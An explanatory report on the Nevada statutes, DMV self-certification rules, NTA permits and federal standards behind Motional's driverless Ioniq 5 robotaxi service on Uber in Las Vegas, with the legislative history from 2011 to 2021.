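# The Nevada rules and permits behind Motional's driverless robotaxis in Las Vegas

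## What began in Las Vegas in December 2026, and which authorities had a say?

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries passengers for hire. On Wednesday, 2 December 2026, Motional, an American self-driving company majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group, began running robotaxis in Las Vegas with no employee in the car to watch its driving and intervene. The cars are electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s, and passengers book them through the ride-hailing company Uber. Neither Hyundai nor Motional had run a commercial driverless service before, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). The rival companies Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Zoox (owned by Amazon) had reached the city first.

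No single licence covers a robotaxi service in Las Vegas. Different state agencies decide whether a car may drive itself and whether a company may sell rides in it. The federal government sets standards for the vehicle itself, and Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, runs the airport. Which of these authorities had a say in December depends on what the service does and what the car must be able to do on its own.

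### The service as it opened

Motional has no consumer app, so passengers book through Uber. When someone inside the service area requests an UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric, Uber may match them with an Ioniq 5. Dnistran describes the next steps in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. A prompt tells the passenger that the car is autonomous, and the passenger can accept or dismiss the match. After accepting, the passenger can follow the car on the live map. Opening the door plays recorded seat belt advice, and the ride starts when the passenger confirms it in the app or on a touchscreen in the car. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that the fare is the same as for a conventional ride.

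Passengers who would rather have a human driver can switch to one, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Those who want a robotaxi can use the "Ride Preferences" setting in the app to raise their odds of being matched with one, but they can't guarantee it.

An Uber customer's odds of getting a driverless car can't be high yet. When the service started on 2 December, fewer than two dozen cars were available in the app, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a digest of news reports. Dnistran put the number at "a handful". A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, but that total includes cars for testing and development, and Motional does only research and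 development in Pittsburgh so far.

According to Uber's December description, passengers can travel between casino pick-up zones on the Strip, venues Downtown, and a number of shopping and community districts. Insurance Journal (2026) gave a more exact list for the supervised service that Motional and Uber had started in March 2026: Resorts World, Encore at the Wynn, the Westgate resort, Downtown, and Town Square, a shopping centre near the airport. The December description does not name Town Square, but it fits as a shopping district.

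The initial service area excludes the airport and highways, AiSeek noted. Leaving out the airport is a large omission in a city of visitors, many of whom first need a ride from the terminal to their hotel. The service also runs only from noon to 10 p.m. every day. TechSpot pointed out that a robotaxi is expensive equipment that pays for itself faster the closer it comes to running around the clock, and Las Vegas has customers at all hours. A ten-hour day with a couple of dozen cars looks more like a cautious first step than a full-scale business. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, has called profitable commercial service at this level of automation a problem the industry has not solved, and the company ties rapid growth to a new vehicle platform and cheaper sensors and computers.

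Motional counts more than 1 million miles of autonomous driving in Las Vegas and, according to Focal News, more than 130,000 rides in its earlier pilot programs, which had a person in the driver's seat. AiSeek noted that the mileage includes trips with safety operators aboard and that Motional has not disclosed what share the cars drove empty. The mileage is evidence of long practice on the city's streets, but it doesn't show how often a human supervisor had to step in or how the cars perform when nobody is there to do so.

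### What the car must be able to do by itself

The usual terms for self-driving cars come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the driving is divided between human and machine. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, but a human has to be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but no human has to be ready to take over because the car can bring itself to safety if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car would have no such conditions and could go wherever a competent human driver could.

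The Ioniq 5 robotaxi is a Level 4 car. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it, includes more than 30 sensors and an onboard computer. The sensors include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The computer uses their readings to determine where the car is, what is moving around it and what to do next. Much of the rest of the car is an ordinary Ioniq 5. AutoDaily, an Australian motoring site, described the 2022 robotaxi as otherwise unchanged from the standard car.

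"Level 4" describes a car's design, and the developer applies the label, which Motional's cars had well before the launch. AutoDaily described the 2022 cars as Level 4. Insurance Journal, citing Uber, called the Ioniq 5 "Level 4-capable" in March 2026, when a human safety operator still sat behind the wheel. The human supervisor left on 2 December without any change in the level. Nevada law likewise defines a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one whose automated driving system is designed for Level 4 or 5, whether or not a person is aboard.

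A Level 4 system can drive itself only under set conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These include the roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to work. For a robotaxi, the most visible part is a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that the car does not cross. TechSpot reported that Waymo, which has begun moving into cities with harsher winters such as Denver, has warned that severe weather could force it to suspend operations. Severe weather is less of a problem in Las Vegas. When conditions rule out robotaxis, Uber can still send a human driver, which is one reason its president, Andrew Macdonald, expects human drivers to remain important.

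A company should sell rides only within its system's operational design domain, but its service area can be smaller than that domain. Motional's service runs until ten at night, and in early December the sun sets in Las Vegas at about half past four, so the system must be designed to drive in the dark. The lack of highway service doesn't show whether highways are outside the domain. Motional may not yet trust the system at highway speeds, or it may simply have wanted to keep a small fleet close together. Airport service depends on the county as well as the car's abilities, because the county has a say over who picks up passengers there.

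If a sensor stops working while an Ioniq 5 is carrying two passengers along the Strip, the automated driving system now has to detect the fault, determine that it can't go on safely and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. In March the human supervisor could have taken the wheel, but now the law requires the car to reach that condition by itself. Engineers and Nevada law both use the term for a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Under the SAE standard, the car can pull out of traffic or stop in its lane, which may be the best available choice but still leave the passengers in an awkward place.

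Motional's remote employees can give a car guidance, such as telling it to avoid a particular road, but the company says they do not steer or drive it. That is consistent with Level 4, in which the car does not need a person, even a remote one, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Passengers can also reach human support through the Uber app or the screen in the car, but this support plays no part in the driving.

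### Who had to agree

Four public bodies have a say in how a driverless ride service operates in Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (Nevada DMV), which registers cars and licenses drivers, is the only body in the state that may regulate automated driving technology. The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) regulates paid passenger transport and issues the permits for driverless ride services. The Clark County Department of Aviation runs Harry Reid International Airport, the city's main airport, and controls commercial pick-ups there. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards that new motor vehicles must meet, investigates defects and can order recalls.

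The table sets out the permissions that a paid driverless ride needs. "NRS" stands for the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state's collected laws.

| Question | Who answers it | Law it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car meet the national safety standards for motor vehicles? | The manufacturer certifies that it does; NHTSA writes the standards and can act if the certification is wrong | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (49 U.S. Code, chapter 301) |
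| May the car drive on Nevada's roads with no human supervisor? | The company certifies to the Nevada DMV that the car meets the state's requirements | NRS chapter 482A |
| May a company charge passengers for rides in it? | The NTA, by granting or refusing a permit | NRS chapter 706B |
| May the car collect passengers at the airport? (only for airport trips) | The Clark County Department of Aviation | NRS chapter 496 and the county's airport ordinances |

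Permission to operate a car without a human driver is separate from permission to charge passengers. A company whose cars meet the Nevada DMV's requirements may run them with no one inside and may give free rides, but it needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) before it can charge fares. The NTA permit doesn't authorize cars to drive themselves, so a paid driverless service must also meet the DMV's requirements.

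Zoox, for example, carried the public through Las Vegas in driverless cars for most of a year before it could charge for rides. It opened the service to the public in September 2025 and began charging in August 2026. To charge, it needed approval from the NTA and, because its vehicle has no steering wheel, an exemption from federal standards written for cars with one.

The two permissions for the Ioniq 5 involve different companies. Motional supplies the car and its automated driving system, but Focal News reported that in August 2026 the NTA approved Aviari Services, an Uber subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides around Las Vegas.

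The agencies also differ in how they approve things. Federal and Nevada vehicle rules both rely on self-certification, in which the company, not the government, declares that the car meets the rules. Neither NHTSA nor the Nevada DMV has to give an Ioniq 5 a driving test before it carries passengers. The NTA does require a company to apply and wait for a decision, but its approval covers the business of selling rides rather than how the car drives.

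The car's federal credentials do little to fill that gap. Nam reported that the Ioniq 5 robotaxi is certified to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and that the Ioniq 5 has a five-star rating from NHTSA and the top award from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. These credentials matter in a taxi, but a car could earn them all with a poor automated driving system or none, because the standards developed around equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the five stars are for crash protection. The day after the launch, Hyundai Motor Group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, predicted to reporters that NHTSA and others would begin to evaluate autonomous vehicles, including their driving performance, in two to two and a half years, which suggests that they do not yet do so.

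Private checks also cover some safety questions. Before the launch, Motional published a safety framework, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed its safety-case program against an industry consortium's recommended practice. A safety case is the organised argument and evidence that the cars are safe enough to run. Uber also sets conditions, and Motional said in March that its robotaxis meet all of Uber's Autonomous Safety Guidelines. Uber can presumably remove a car from its app for falling short of them, but the guidelines are terms between business partners, and meeting them does not replace either of the Nevada permissions.

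## When does Nevada law allow a car on the road with no one inside?

A car may drive on Nevada's roads with no one inside if it is a fully autonomous vehicle, one built for Level 4 or 5, and can reach a minimal risk condition when its automated driving system fails. Before the car drives, its manufacturer, the system's developer or a licensed private facility must certify to the Nevada DMV that the car meets the state's requirements, and the owner must register it. These rules come from Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which the Legislature wrote, and Chapter 482A of the Nevada Administrative Code, which contains the DMV's regulations.

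### The human operator and the exception

By default, Section 070 of the statute requires a human operator in any autonomous vehicle being tested or operated on a Nevada highway. The operator must sit where they can take manual control immediately, and must be capable of doing so if the system fails or another emergency arises. In a robotaxi, that person is the human supervisor. "Highway" here covers any public road open to vehicles, including side streets.

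The second half of section 070 exempts a fully autonomous vehicle from the requirement while its automated driving system is engaged, provided that the vehicle satisfies section 080(2)(b). That paragraph requires the car to be able to achieve a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves the system unable to perform the "dynamic driving task" within its operational design domain. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and signalling, but not choosing a destination or scheduling the trip.

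Steven Hill, who then ran the governor's Office of Economic Development, gave legislators an example of how a car might handle a system failure on its own. He said Waymo's cars had a second computer solely to take over if the main one failed, and that it could pull the car to the side of the road and stop it, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017). A Level 3 car, which relies on a person in that situation, must instead have a switch within the operator's reach, an indicator that shows when the system is driving, and an alert that tells the operator to take over.

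The statute's "reasonably safe state" is a loose standard that sets no time limit, distance or place for the stop. Cory Hunt, Hill's colleague, told the Assembly committee that the car would have to get to the side of the road rather than simply brake in the middle. The enacted definition doesn't include that requirement, so a car that stops in its lane could comply if stopping there was reasonably safe in the circumstances.

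The requirement to reach a minimal risk condition also applies only when the automated driving system can no longer drive. A system that is working normally but miscalculates a cyclist's speed has not failed in this sense, so a car could meet the requirement and still drive badly.

The other substantive requirement is that the car be able to obey traffic law, but the drafting is awkward. Section 080(2) requires a vehicle to be capable of complying with Nevada's motor vehicle and traffic laws, unless the DMV grants an exemption, but it applies to vehicles on the road "with a human operator". For driverless cars, section 070 refers only to paragraph (b). Read literally, the two sections might not apply the requirement to an empty car, but that can't have been the intention. Hunt told the Assembly committee that driverless cars would also have to be able to obey the traffic laws, though the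 draft under discussion arranged the section differently. Every applicant must also certify this on the DMV's testing form. Hunt's example of an exemption was a car that has to cross a double yellow line to get around a construction worker.

Traffic laws assign many duties to a "driver", so Nevada needed a further rule for cars without one. Under section 200, the state's motor vehicle and traffic laws cannot be interpreted to require a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while its automated driving system is operating it. The car must still stop at a red light, but the system counts as performing the physical acts the law would otherwise require of a person, except those that make no sense for a machine. Hunt explained that without this section, legislators would have had to add "or automated driving system" wherever the statutes mentioned a driver.

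The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), which created the present rules, also gives passengers some protection by changing the traffic code's definition of "driver". An individual who causes a fully autonomous vehicle's system to engage is not its driver unless they also own the vehicle. A passenger who taps the screen in an Ioniq 5 to start the ride therefore doesn't become responsible for its driving. Under the DMV's regulations, whoever causes an autonomous vehicle to engage is its "operator", whether or not they are in the car, so a car with no one inside can still have a legal operator.

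### How Nevada arrived at the rule

When Nevada began to legislate, it wasn't clear that a self-driving car needed permission. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, argued that such a car should be lawful wherever no law forbade it, and that Assembly Bill 511 would remove any doubt in Nevada. The version Calo described put the state's Department of Transportation in charge, but the final bill gave that role to the DMV. It passed 36 to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate (Nevada Legislature, 2011). According to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), a paper by the Legislature's research staff, this made Nevada the first state to authorize the operation of autonomous vehicles.

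The 2011 act left the DMV to write most of the rules. The old text of section 100, in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Adoption of regulations to authorize operation; requirements* (2013), required the department to set minimum safety standards for autonomous vehicles and to restrict testing to specified areas.

The DMV did so in a regulation that took effect on 1 March 2012. Under the Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), a company that wanted to test had to:

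- show that its vehicles had already driven at least 10,000 miles autonomously, in varied weather, on varied roads and at different times of day;
- demonstrate its technology to the DMV for approval;
- propose the places where it wanted to test and satisfy the DMV that its cars could handle them;
- keep two trained people in each car during tests, unless the DMV agreed otherwise;
- post a bond or cash deposit of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars.

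Each test car also had to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company had to affirm that the car was safe.

The same regulation was much less strict about driving after testing. An operator could send a car out empty if the manufacturer or a licensed certification facility certified that it could run with no operator inside. The operator needed a special driving licence endorsement, which cost $5. The car needed technology to "safely move out of traffic and come to a stop" if it failed with nobody inside, which is stricter than today's minimal risk condition. On paper, Nevada therefore allowed some empty cars five years before the law usually credited with allowing them.

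In 2013 the Legislature changed the law at the request of the carmakers. Senator Moises Denis sponsored Senate Bill 313, and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, argued for it. The bill added the human operator to the statute for the first time, in section 070. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Testing autonomous vehicle* (2014) required the operator to sit within reach of the controls, monitor the car and be able to take over, but only during testing. The alliance's representative, Alfredo Alonso, told senators that the requirement was for safety on actual streets.

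The $5 million requirement for testing dates from the same year. In the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013), Alonso called the DMV's existing $1 million bond too low and said that Florida and California had chosen $5 million. The larger bond was meant to provide money after an accident, since Alonso knew of no insurance for such vehicles, and to exclude amateurs converting cars in their garages, who could not afford it. Because established carmakers could easily afford the bond, it does little to separate good automated driving systems from bad ones.

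By 2017 the law on ordinary operation had become unclear. Hill told the Assembly committee that Nevada allowed at least personal use of a car without a driver, but that people disagreed about commercial use. Hill knew of no vehicle then operating fully autonomously in the state. The Office of Economic Development wanted to settle the question and regain the lead it believed Nevada had lost to other states. It brought forward Assembly Bill 69, which Governor Brian Sandoval signed on 16 June 2017, according to TTNews' *Autonomous Vehicles in Nevada Roll Forward With New Legislation*.

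AB 69 replaced the state's own definition of self-driving technology with the SAE levels. It extended the human operator rule in section 070 from testing to operation as well, but exempted Level 4 and 5 vehicles in both cases. It dropped the operator's duty to monitor the car, since a Level 3 system monitors the road itself. In section 200, it replaced the licence endorsement with a rule that no human driver is necessary. The endorsement had made little sense for passengers, some of whom might want a driverless car because they can't get a licence.

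The bill also removed much of the authority the 2011 act had given the DMV. Section 100 no longer required the department to set minimum safety standards or confine testing to certain areas. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2017) record Hunt saying that the bill scaled back the department's authority, including some existing safety standards, to establish "a more appropriate role for State regulation". At the 25-minute hearing, Waymo, General Motors and the Nevada Trucking Association spoke in support, and nobody spoke against.

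### What the DMV receives

The DMV rewrote its regulations to match, effective 30 August 2018. Their main requirement is a certificate of compliance. For operation, this may come from the vehicle's manufacturer, the manufacturer or developer of its automated driving system, or a private certification facility licensed by the DMV. It must be on the DMV's form and certify that the vehicle or its system meets the applicable requirements of sections 070 and 080. The DMV also uses the name "certificate of compliance" for the document it sends back after accepting the company's packet.

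A company can apply for permission to test or to operate, and the requirements differ. The table draws on the statute, the regulations, and the Nevada DMV's February presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

| | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV's certificate covers | The individual vehicles that the company lists | All vehicles of the listed make, model and year |
| Plates and registration | Red test plates; no ordinary registration needed | Registration needed, as for other cars |
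| Financial cover | $5 million in insurance, bond or cash, plus the state's minimum insurance | The state's minimum insurance |
| DMV certification fees | $100, plus $20.50 per vehicle for new plates | None |
| Crash reports to the DMV | Required after an injury or more than $750 of damage | Not required |

When a company finishes testing and puts its driverless cars into regular use, the state's financial requirements fall to the same minimum insurance as for a family car: $25,000 for injury to one person, $50,000 for all injuries in an accident and $20,000 for property damage. For paid rides, a separate law adds insurance requirements that the NTA administers. A company that operates its own driverless cars without selling rides would face only the DMV's minimum.

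The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024) requires a company's principal agent to initial statements, under penalty of perjury, that an insurer covers each car, that the car carries the federal label or has a federal exemption, and that it can obey Nevada's traffic laws. If no human operator will be aboard, the agent must also certify that the car can achieve a minimal risk condition. The form repeats the statute's definition of that condition and requires no test results, engineering documents or description of the operational design domain. Once the DMV approves an application for processing, processing takes seven to ten business days.

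The operating packet works on the same principle. The Nevada DMV's *Alternative Electronic Transportation System Vehicle Certification Registry* (2023), the equivalent form for another class of self-driving vehicle, has almost the same statements and the same oath, but it lists make, model and year instead of individual cars.

DMV staff review the packet only to check whether the company has met the filing requirements. The DMV states on its website that it does not test or certify vehicles. Jude Hurin, a DMV administrator, told the Assembly committee in 2017 that the department collected no technical data from companies and did not think it would know what to do with such data. At that time, though, applicants for testing had to explain their backup systems and how they trained their test drivers. The current testing form does not require this.

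Certification by make, model and year suits brakes and headlights better than it suits an automated driving system. Two Ioniq 5s of the same year could run different versions of Motional's software, and an update could quickly change how the whole fleet drives. The DMV requires a new packet when a company puts its technology into another make or model, but its published guidance doesn't mention software updates. Under the DMV's form for the other class of vehicle, a company has to recertify after a technology change only if the change makes the minimal risk requirement apply for the first time, so an update to a car that was already Level 4 would not require recertification.

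Nevada's regulations make documents about the testing or operation of an autonomous vehicle confidential. The DMV may release them only with the company's consent or a court order, so the public cannot easily check the filings.

A company that wants its cars certified by an outsider can use a licensed certification facility. To open one, an applicant pays a $300 fee and posts a $500,000 bond, and the DMV may ask to inspect the site and watch how it certifies cars. In 2012 applicants had to prove their expertise to the DMV, but now they only have to certify that they have it. A manufacturer's own certificate has the same legal effect as a facility's, so a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a facility's certificate.

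### What the DMV may not ask for

The DMV could not require much more even if it wanted to. Section 100 allows it to adopt regulations on testing and operation only if they are consistent with the chapter and "do not impose additional requirements" on testing or operation. The DMV may require certification, license the certification facilities, and make rules about plates, registration and drivers' licences and training, as long as these don't unreasonably impede autonomous vehicles.

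Section 100 bars the DMV from imposing additional requirements on automated driving systems. The DMV therefore could not make every robotaxi pass a driving test in heavy traffic before carrying anyone, or bring back the 10,000-mile requirement, the demonstration to officials, the approved areas or the recording of sensor data before a crash. Other agencies and cities cannot add requirements either, because section 110 makes the DMV the only body that may regulate the technology. Only the Legislature can, and its next regular session begins in February 2027.

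A DMV regulation can't take effect until at least 180 days after it is adopted, and the statute has no exception for urgent rules. Hunt said this grace period would let companies adjust without suspending their service, and that officials would ask companies to stop if there was a safety issue.

During the 2017 hearing, Assemblyman Justin Watkins objected that the bill would have legislators "regulate in the dark" because it covered Level 5 cars, which did not yet exist. Hill replied that the state could change the regulations as the industry developed. The enacted section allows this only to a limited extent. For example, the DMV can adopt a newer edition of the SAE standard, but it can't require companies to show that they have fixed a newly discovered weakness in driverless cars before their cars go on the road.

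### The federal label

Section 080(1) also requires an autonomous vehicle to carry the certification label prescribed by a federal regulation, 49 C.F.R. § 567.4, before Nevada will register it. On this label, which new cars have on or near the driver's door, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle met all applicable federal safety standards on the date of manufacture.

Until 2017, the subsection required the vehicle to meet all applicable federal standards. AB 69 replaced that requirement with one that the vehicle have the label, which a clerk can verify more easily.

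The Ioniq 5 robotaxi meets the condition because it has a steering wheel and pedals and is certified to the federal standards. Motional therefore needs no exemption, and the federal limit on the number of exempted vehicles doesn't affect it.

Zoox had a harder time because it designed its robotaxi from scratch, without a steering wheel. Most federal standards date from a time when, as NHTSA's administrator Jonathan Morrison put it, nobody imagined a vehicle that could drive itself. NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides in August 2025 and a second one, for commercial service, on 30 July 2026. Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that the second exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles over two years, but that the company still had to obtain state and local approval.

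An exempted vehicle can satisfy Nevada's label requirement. Section 080(1) requires only a label, and federal rules require the manufacturer to attach a version that names the standards from which the vehicle is exempt. The DMV's presentation describes a stricter requirement, compliance with all federal standards, but the DMV expressly accepts proof of an exemption on its testing form.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals, so Zoox may eventually not need an exemption. The rule was still pending when the agency approved Zoox's commercial exemption.

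### Is a company's own certification enough?

Hunt's main argument for self-certification in 2017 was that cars were already regulated this way. For 50 years the federal government had set safety standards, manufacturers had certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA had investigated and ordered recalls when something went wrong. Nevada would do the same for automated driving.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a manufacturer that certifies a car's brakes measures them against a detailed federal standard, with test procedures that NHTSA can repeat. Hunt acknowledged that no federal standards for autonomous vehicles existed. Nevada's requirements don't fill that gap, since "reasonably safe" isn't something an engineer can measure. The lack of a measurable standard also limits the penalties for a false certificate. Perjury law can apply to an executive who signs while knowing that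 the car can't stop on its own, but not to one who sincerely overrates the system.

Hunt also argued that regulators could act before anyone got hurt. A small company, comma.ai, had planned to sell a $1,000 kit that gave some Acuras limited self-driving abilities. Federal officials and the California DMV sent the company pointed questions and threatened penalties, and the next day it announced it was leaving the business. The episode shows that a regulator can stop a doubtful product quickly, at least when the company is small. It offers weaker support for Nevada's system, because one of the two regulators was a state department that asked about the technology, and Nevada's DMV had told legislators that it did not collect technical data.

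A better argument is that a company can get through Nevada's testing process in weeks, without waiting for officials to learn how its system works. Hill presented this openness as a way to attract jobs and investment, and also claimed that autonomous vehicles were already safer than human drivers in the right places and conditions. If that is true of a particular car, each month of official testing leads to crashes that the car would have avoided. But a state with no independent check has to take the company's word for which cars are safer.

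Official tests also go out of date. Nevada's 2012 threshold of ten thousand autonomous miles was hard to meet at the time, but Motional now counts more than a million in Las Vegas alone, so the DMV would learn nothing about its cars from the old threshold. Federal standards caused the same problem on a larger scale when rules that made sense for human drivers held up Zoox's vehicle, which didn't need a steering wheel. A poorly chosen test could also reward companies that train for the test. These problems don't rule out a check that can change with the technology, such as an independent review of a company's safety case, but section 100 prevents the DMV from requiring that too.

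In 2017, Assemblyman Michael Sprinkle asked how Nevada could know that a certification was accurate when much of the testing took place in other states, and where legislators could see the results. Hurin answered that the DMV collected reports of crashes and traffic citations during tests in Nevada, but no technical data. Hurin also pointed out that companies had been able to certify their own vehicles for sale since 2012, so AB 69 was putting an existing practice into statute. But under the 2012 regulation, officials also looked at the technology before testing, and the new law kept only the self-certification.

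In 2026, Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, raised a similar objection to Zoox's federal exemption. He told the Associated Press that the company had made promises with "no data behind" them. Zoox at least had to apply for that exemption and make a case for it, whereas Nevada requires only a company's sworn statement.

A state can do without advance checks if it finds problems quickly afterwards, but the evidence suggests Nevada may struggle to do so. Funk and O'Neil reported the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's complaint that most companies don't disclose how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the federal data. Nevada adds little to those data once a car moves from testing to operation, because crashes no longer have to be reported to the DMV.

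Some Nevada officials seem to think the program could be improved. The DMV's February presentation mentioned that a working group on the traffic safety side of the autonomous vehicle program first met in January 2026. The group hopes to make the process and everyone's responsibilities clearer to agencies, companies and the public. It could recommend an independent check before launch, but the Legislature would have to change section 100 before the DMV could require one.

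## What changed in law when Motional's human supervisors left the car?

Once the human supervisors left, Motional could not offer paid rides under Chapter 706A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which governs transportation network companies such as Uber. That chapter lets these companies offer self-driving cars only with a supervisor inside. Paid rides without a supervisor require an autonomous vehicle network company (AVNC) permit under Chapter 706B. Nevada also requires a human operator by default, and Motional's car may drive without one only because it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

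### Eight years with someone in the car

A division of the car-parts company Aptiv began carrying the Las Vegas public in self-driving cars through Lyft in May 2018. The division became part of Motional, which Aptiv formed with Hyundai in 2020. VentureBeat reported that passengers had to opt in and that a human supervisor sat behind the wheel on every trip. The supervisor drove in parking lots and pick-up areas, where the cars had to be in manual mode. The Lyft service reached 100,000 rides in 2020, although the pandemic interrupted it that year.

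In November 2020 Motional announced that Nevada had given it permission to test cars with nobody behind the wheel. The company planned to start on closed courses and then move to public roads. The Nevada DMV probably gave this permission by accepting Motional's testing paperwork, not by finding that the cars drove well.

Motional began the tests on public roads in February 2021. Several cars passed through intersections, turned across oncoming traffic and dealt with pedestrians and cyclists, according to Motional (2021). The driver's seat was empty, but an employee called a safety steward sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. Motional said on 22 February that no steward had needed to, but the tests had begun that month, so the record covered three weeks at most.

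A steward who can stop the car from the passenger seat but can't steer it probably doesn't qualify as the human operator in Chapter 482A. If so, these cars already depended on the exemption for fully autonomous vehicles, even with a steward on board.

TÜV SÜD, an outside reviewer, spent 18 months interviewing Motional's employees, studying designs and examining test results before it endorsed driving with an empty driver's seat. The trade press called the endorsement an "AV permit", TÜV SÜD's own name for the service it sells, but it gave Motional no legal rights. Christian Gnandt, TÜV SÜD's head of automated driving, explained that American law did not require an outside assessment before testing (James, 2021, *Motional awarded AV permit from TÜV Süd for Las Vegas robotaxi trial*).

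This review was much more thorough than anything Nevada asked for, but it covered only test drives by part of Motional's fleet, on defined routes, with a steward aboard. It is weak evidence about an Ioniq 5 that carries passengers without a steward more than five years later.

A driverless service for the public took much longer than Motional expected. In 2020 Laura Major, then its chief technology officer, expected driverless robotaxis to be available in 2022. By May 2021 the company had moved its target to 2023. It still had that target on 7 December 2022, when it began offering Uber customers in Las Vegas rides in the Ioniq 5, with supervisors aboard "to lay the groundwork" (Motional, 2022).

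Motional didn't launch its driverless service in 2023 as planned, and the supervised service stopped in 2024. The company was restructuring, cutting jobs and giving commercial services a lower priority, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Relaunches Robotaxi Service in Vegas*. Rides resumed on 13 March 2026, again with an employee behind the wheel. Motional (2026) promised a driverless service by the end of the year and met that deadline.

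It is unclear when Motional obtained the DMV certificate that covers the Ioniq 5 in regular operation, and the DMV's confidentiality rules make the date hard for an outsider to check. The 2020 permission can't be that certificate, because it was for testing and the Ioniq 5 joined the service two years later. The certificate should have existed by 2 December 2026, since an AVNC may not connect passengers to a car that does not comply with Chapter 482A. But Motional could have filed it well before then, because a company certifies what the car is able to do and can keep a supervisor aboard for as long as it likes afterwards.

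### The category Motional asked for

The Legislature left a gap when it created Chapter 706B in 2017. The new chapter covered paid rides in fully autonomous vehicles and Chapter 706A covered rides with human drivers, but Motional's service with Lyft had features of both. Sam Wempe, Motional's director of government relations, told legislators in 2021 that everyone had expected a "step change" from human drivers to full autonomy, but that the transition was turning out to be gradual.

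The immediate problem was how the supervisors were paid. Chapter 706A defines a driver as a natural person who operates a car that they own, lease or have authority to use, and who makes their own agreement with the transportation network company. An Uber driver with a private car fits this definition. Motional's supervisors were salaried employees in the company's cars, and the rules allowed only the transportation network company to pay drivers. By paying its own staff, Motional risked breaking a rule against kickbacks.

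Motional didn't want to solve this by transferring its supervisors to Lyft. Wempe said they needed to be Motional employees because they trained for weeks and had to learn how the car would behave after each software release. They received a full-time salary and benefits, took no tips and earned the same regardless of how many rides they supervised.

Motional first asked Senator Dallas Harris for a narrow change that would let it pay its staff. After talks with the Legislature's lawyers, the NTA and ride-hailing companies, the request grew into Senate Bill 288, a framework for supervised robotaxis. Motional executives presented the bill with Harris in March 2021, according to The Nevada Independent's *Surge pricing in emergencies, monitored self-driving cars among bills affecting ride-hailing companies* (2021). Nobody else testified that day. The Senate passed the bill 21 to 0 and the Assembly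 39 to 2, and it took effect on 10 June 2021, according to the Nevada Legislature's record of its passage, *Senate Bill 288* (2021).

The bill added three definitions, which still stand in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706A* (2026):

- A *monitored autonomous vehicle* is an autonomous vehicle with a monitor "physically present at all times during the operation of the vehicle".
- The *monitor* is the human supervisor, whom the provider employs to stay in the car and ensure that it drives safely and obeys traffic law.
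- The *monitored autonomous vehicle provider* owns and operates the car, and pays a transportation network company a fee to be connected with passengers.

The provider therefore fills the role of the human driver in an ordinary Uber ride, supplying the car and getting passengers through another company's app. The supervisor may accept pay for the work only from the provider, which reverses the rule that had worried Motional.

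Legislators spent more time on who would be responsible for a crash. Senator Keith Pickard feared a "litigation nightmare" if a supervisor took control and then hit something. Abe Ghabra of Motional answered that the company was responsible whichever employee was in the car. In May, however, Wempe told an Assembly committee that the supervisor was the driver for the entire trip, even while the system was driving.

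Justin Watkins, who had criticised the 2017 bill as an assemblyman, opposed this one on behalf of the Nevada Justice Association. According to the Nevada Legislature's minutes of the May hearing, he argued that the draft did not define the supervisor as the driver, even if Motional's witnesses intended it to. An injured person might then have to work out whether to blame a manufacturing defect, a software fault, a careless supervisor or a hacker. Watkins wanted everyone who had put the car on the road to share liability. The minutes also record an objection that required insurance would fall from $5 million to $1.5 million with a passenger aboard, and further when the car was logged off from the app.

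Matthew Walker, who represented Motional, replied that the bill was the wrong place to upend decades of car insurance practice. He also said the $5 million required for testing came on top of the ride-hailing minimums. This suggests that the cars in the Lyft service had testing registrations, even though they carried the public.

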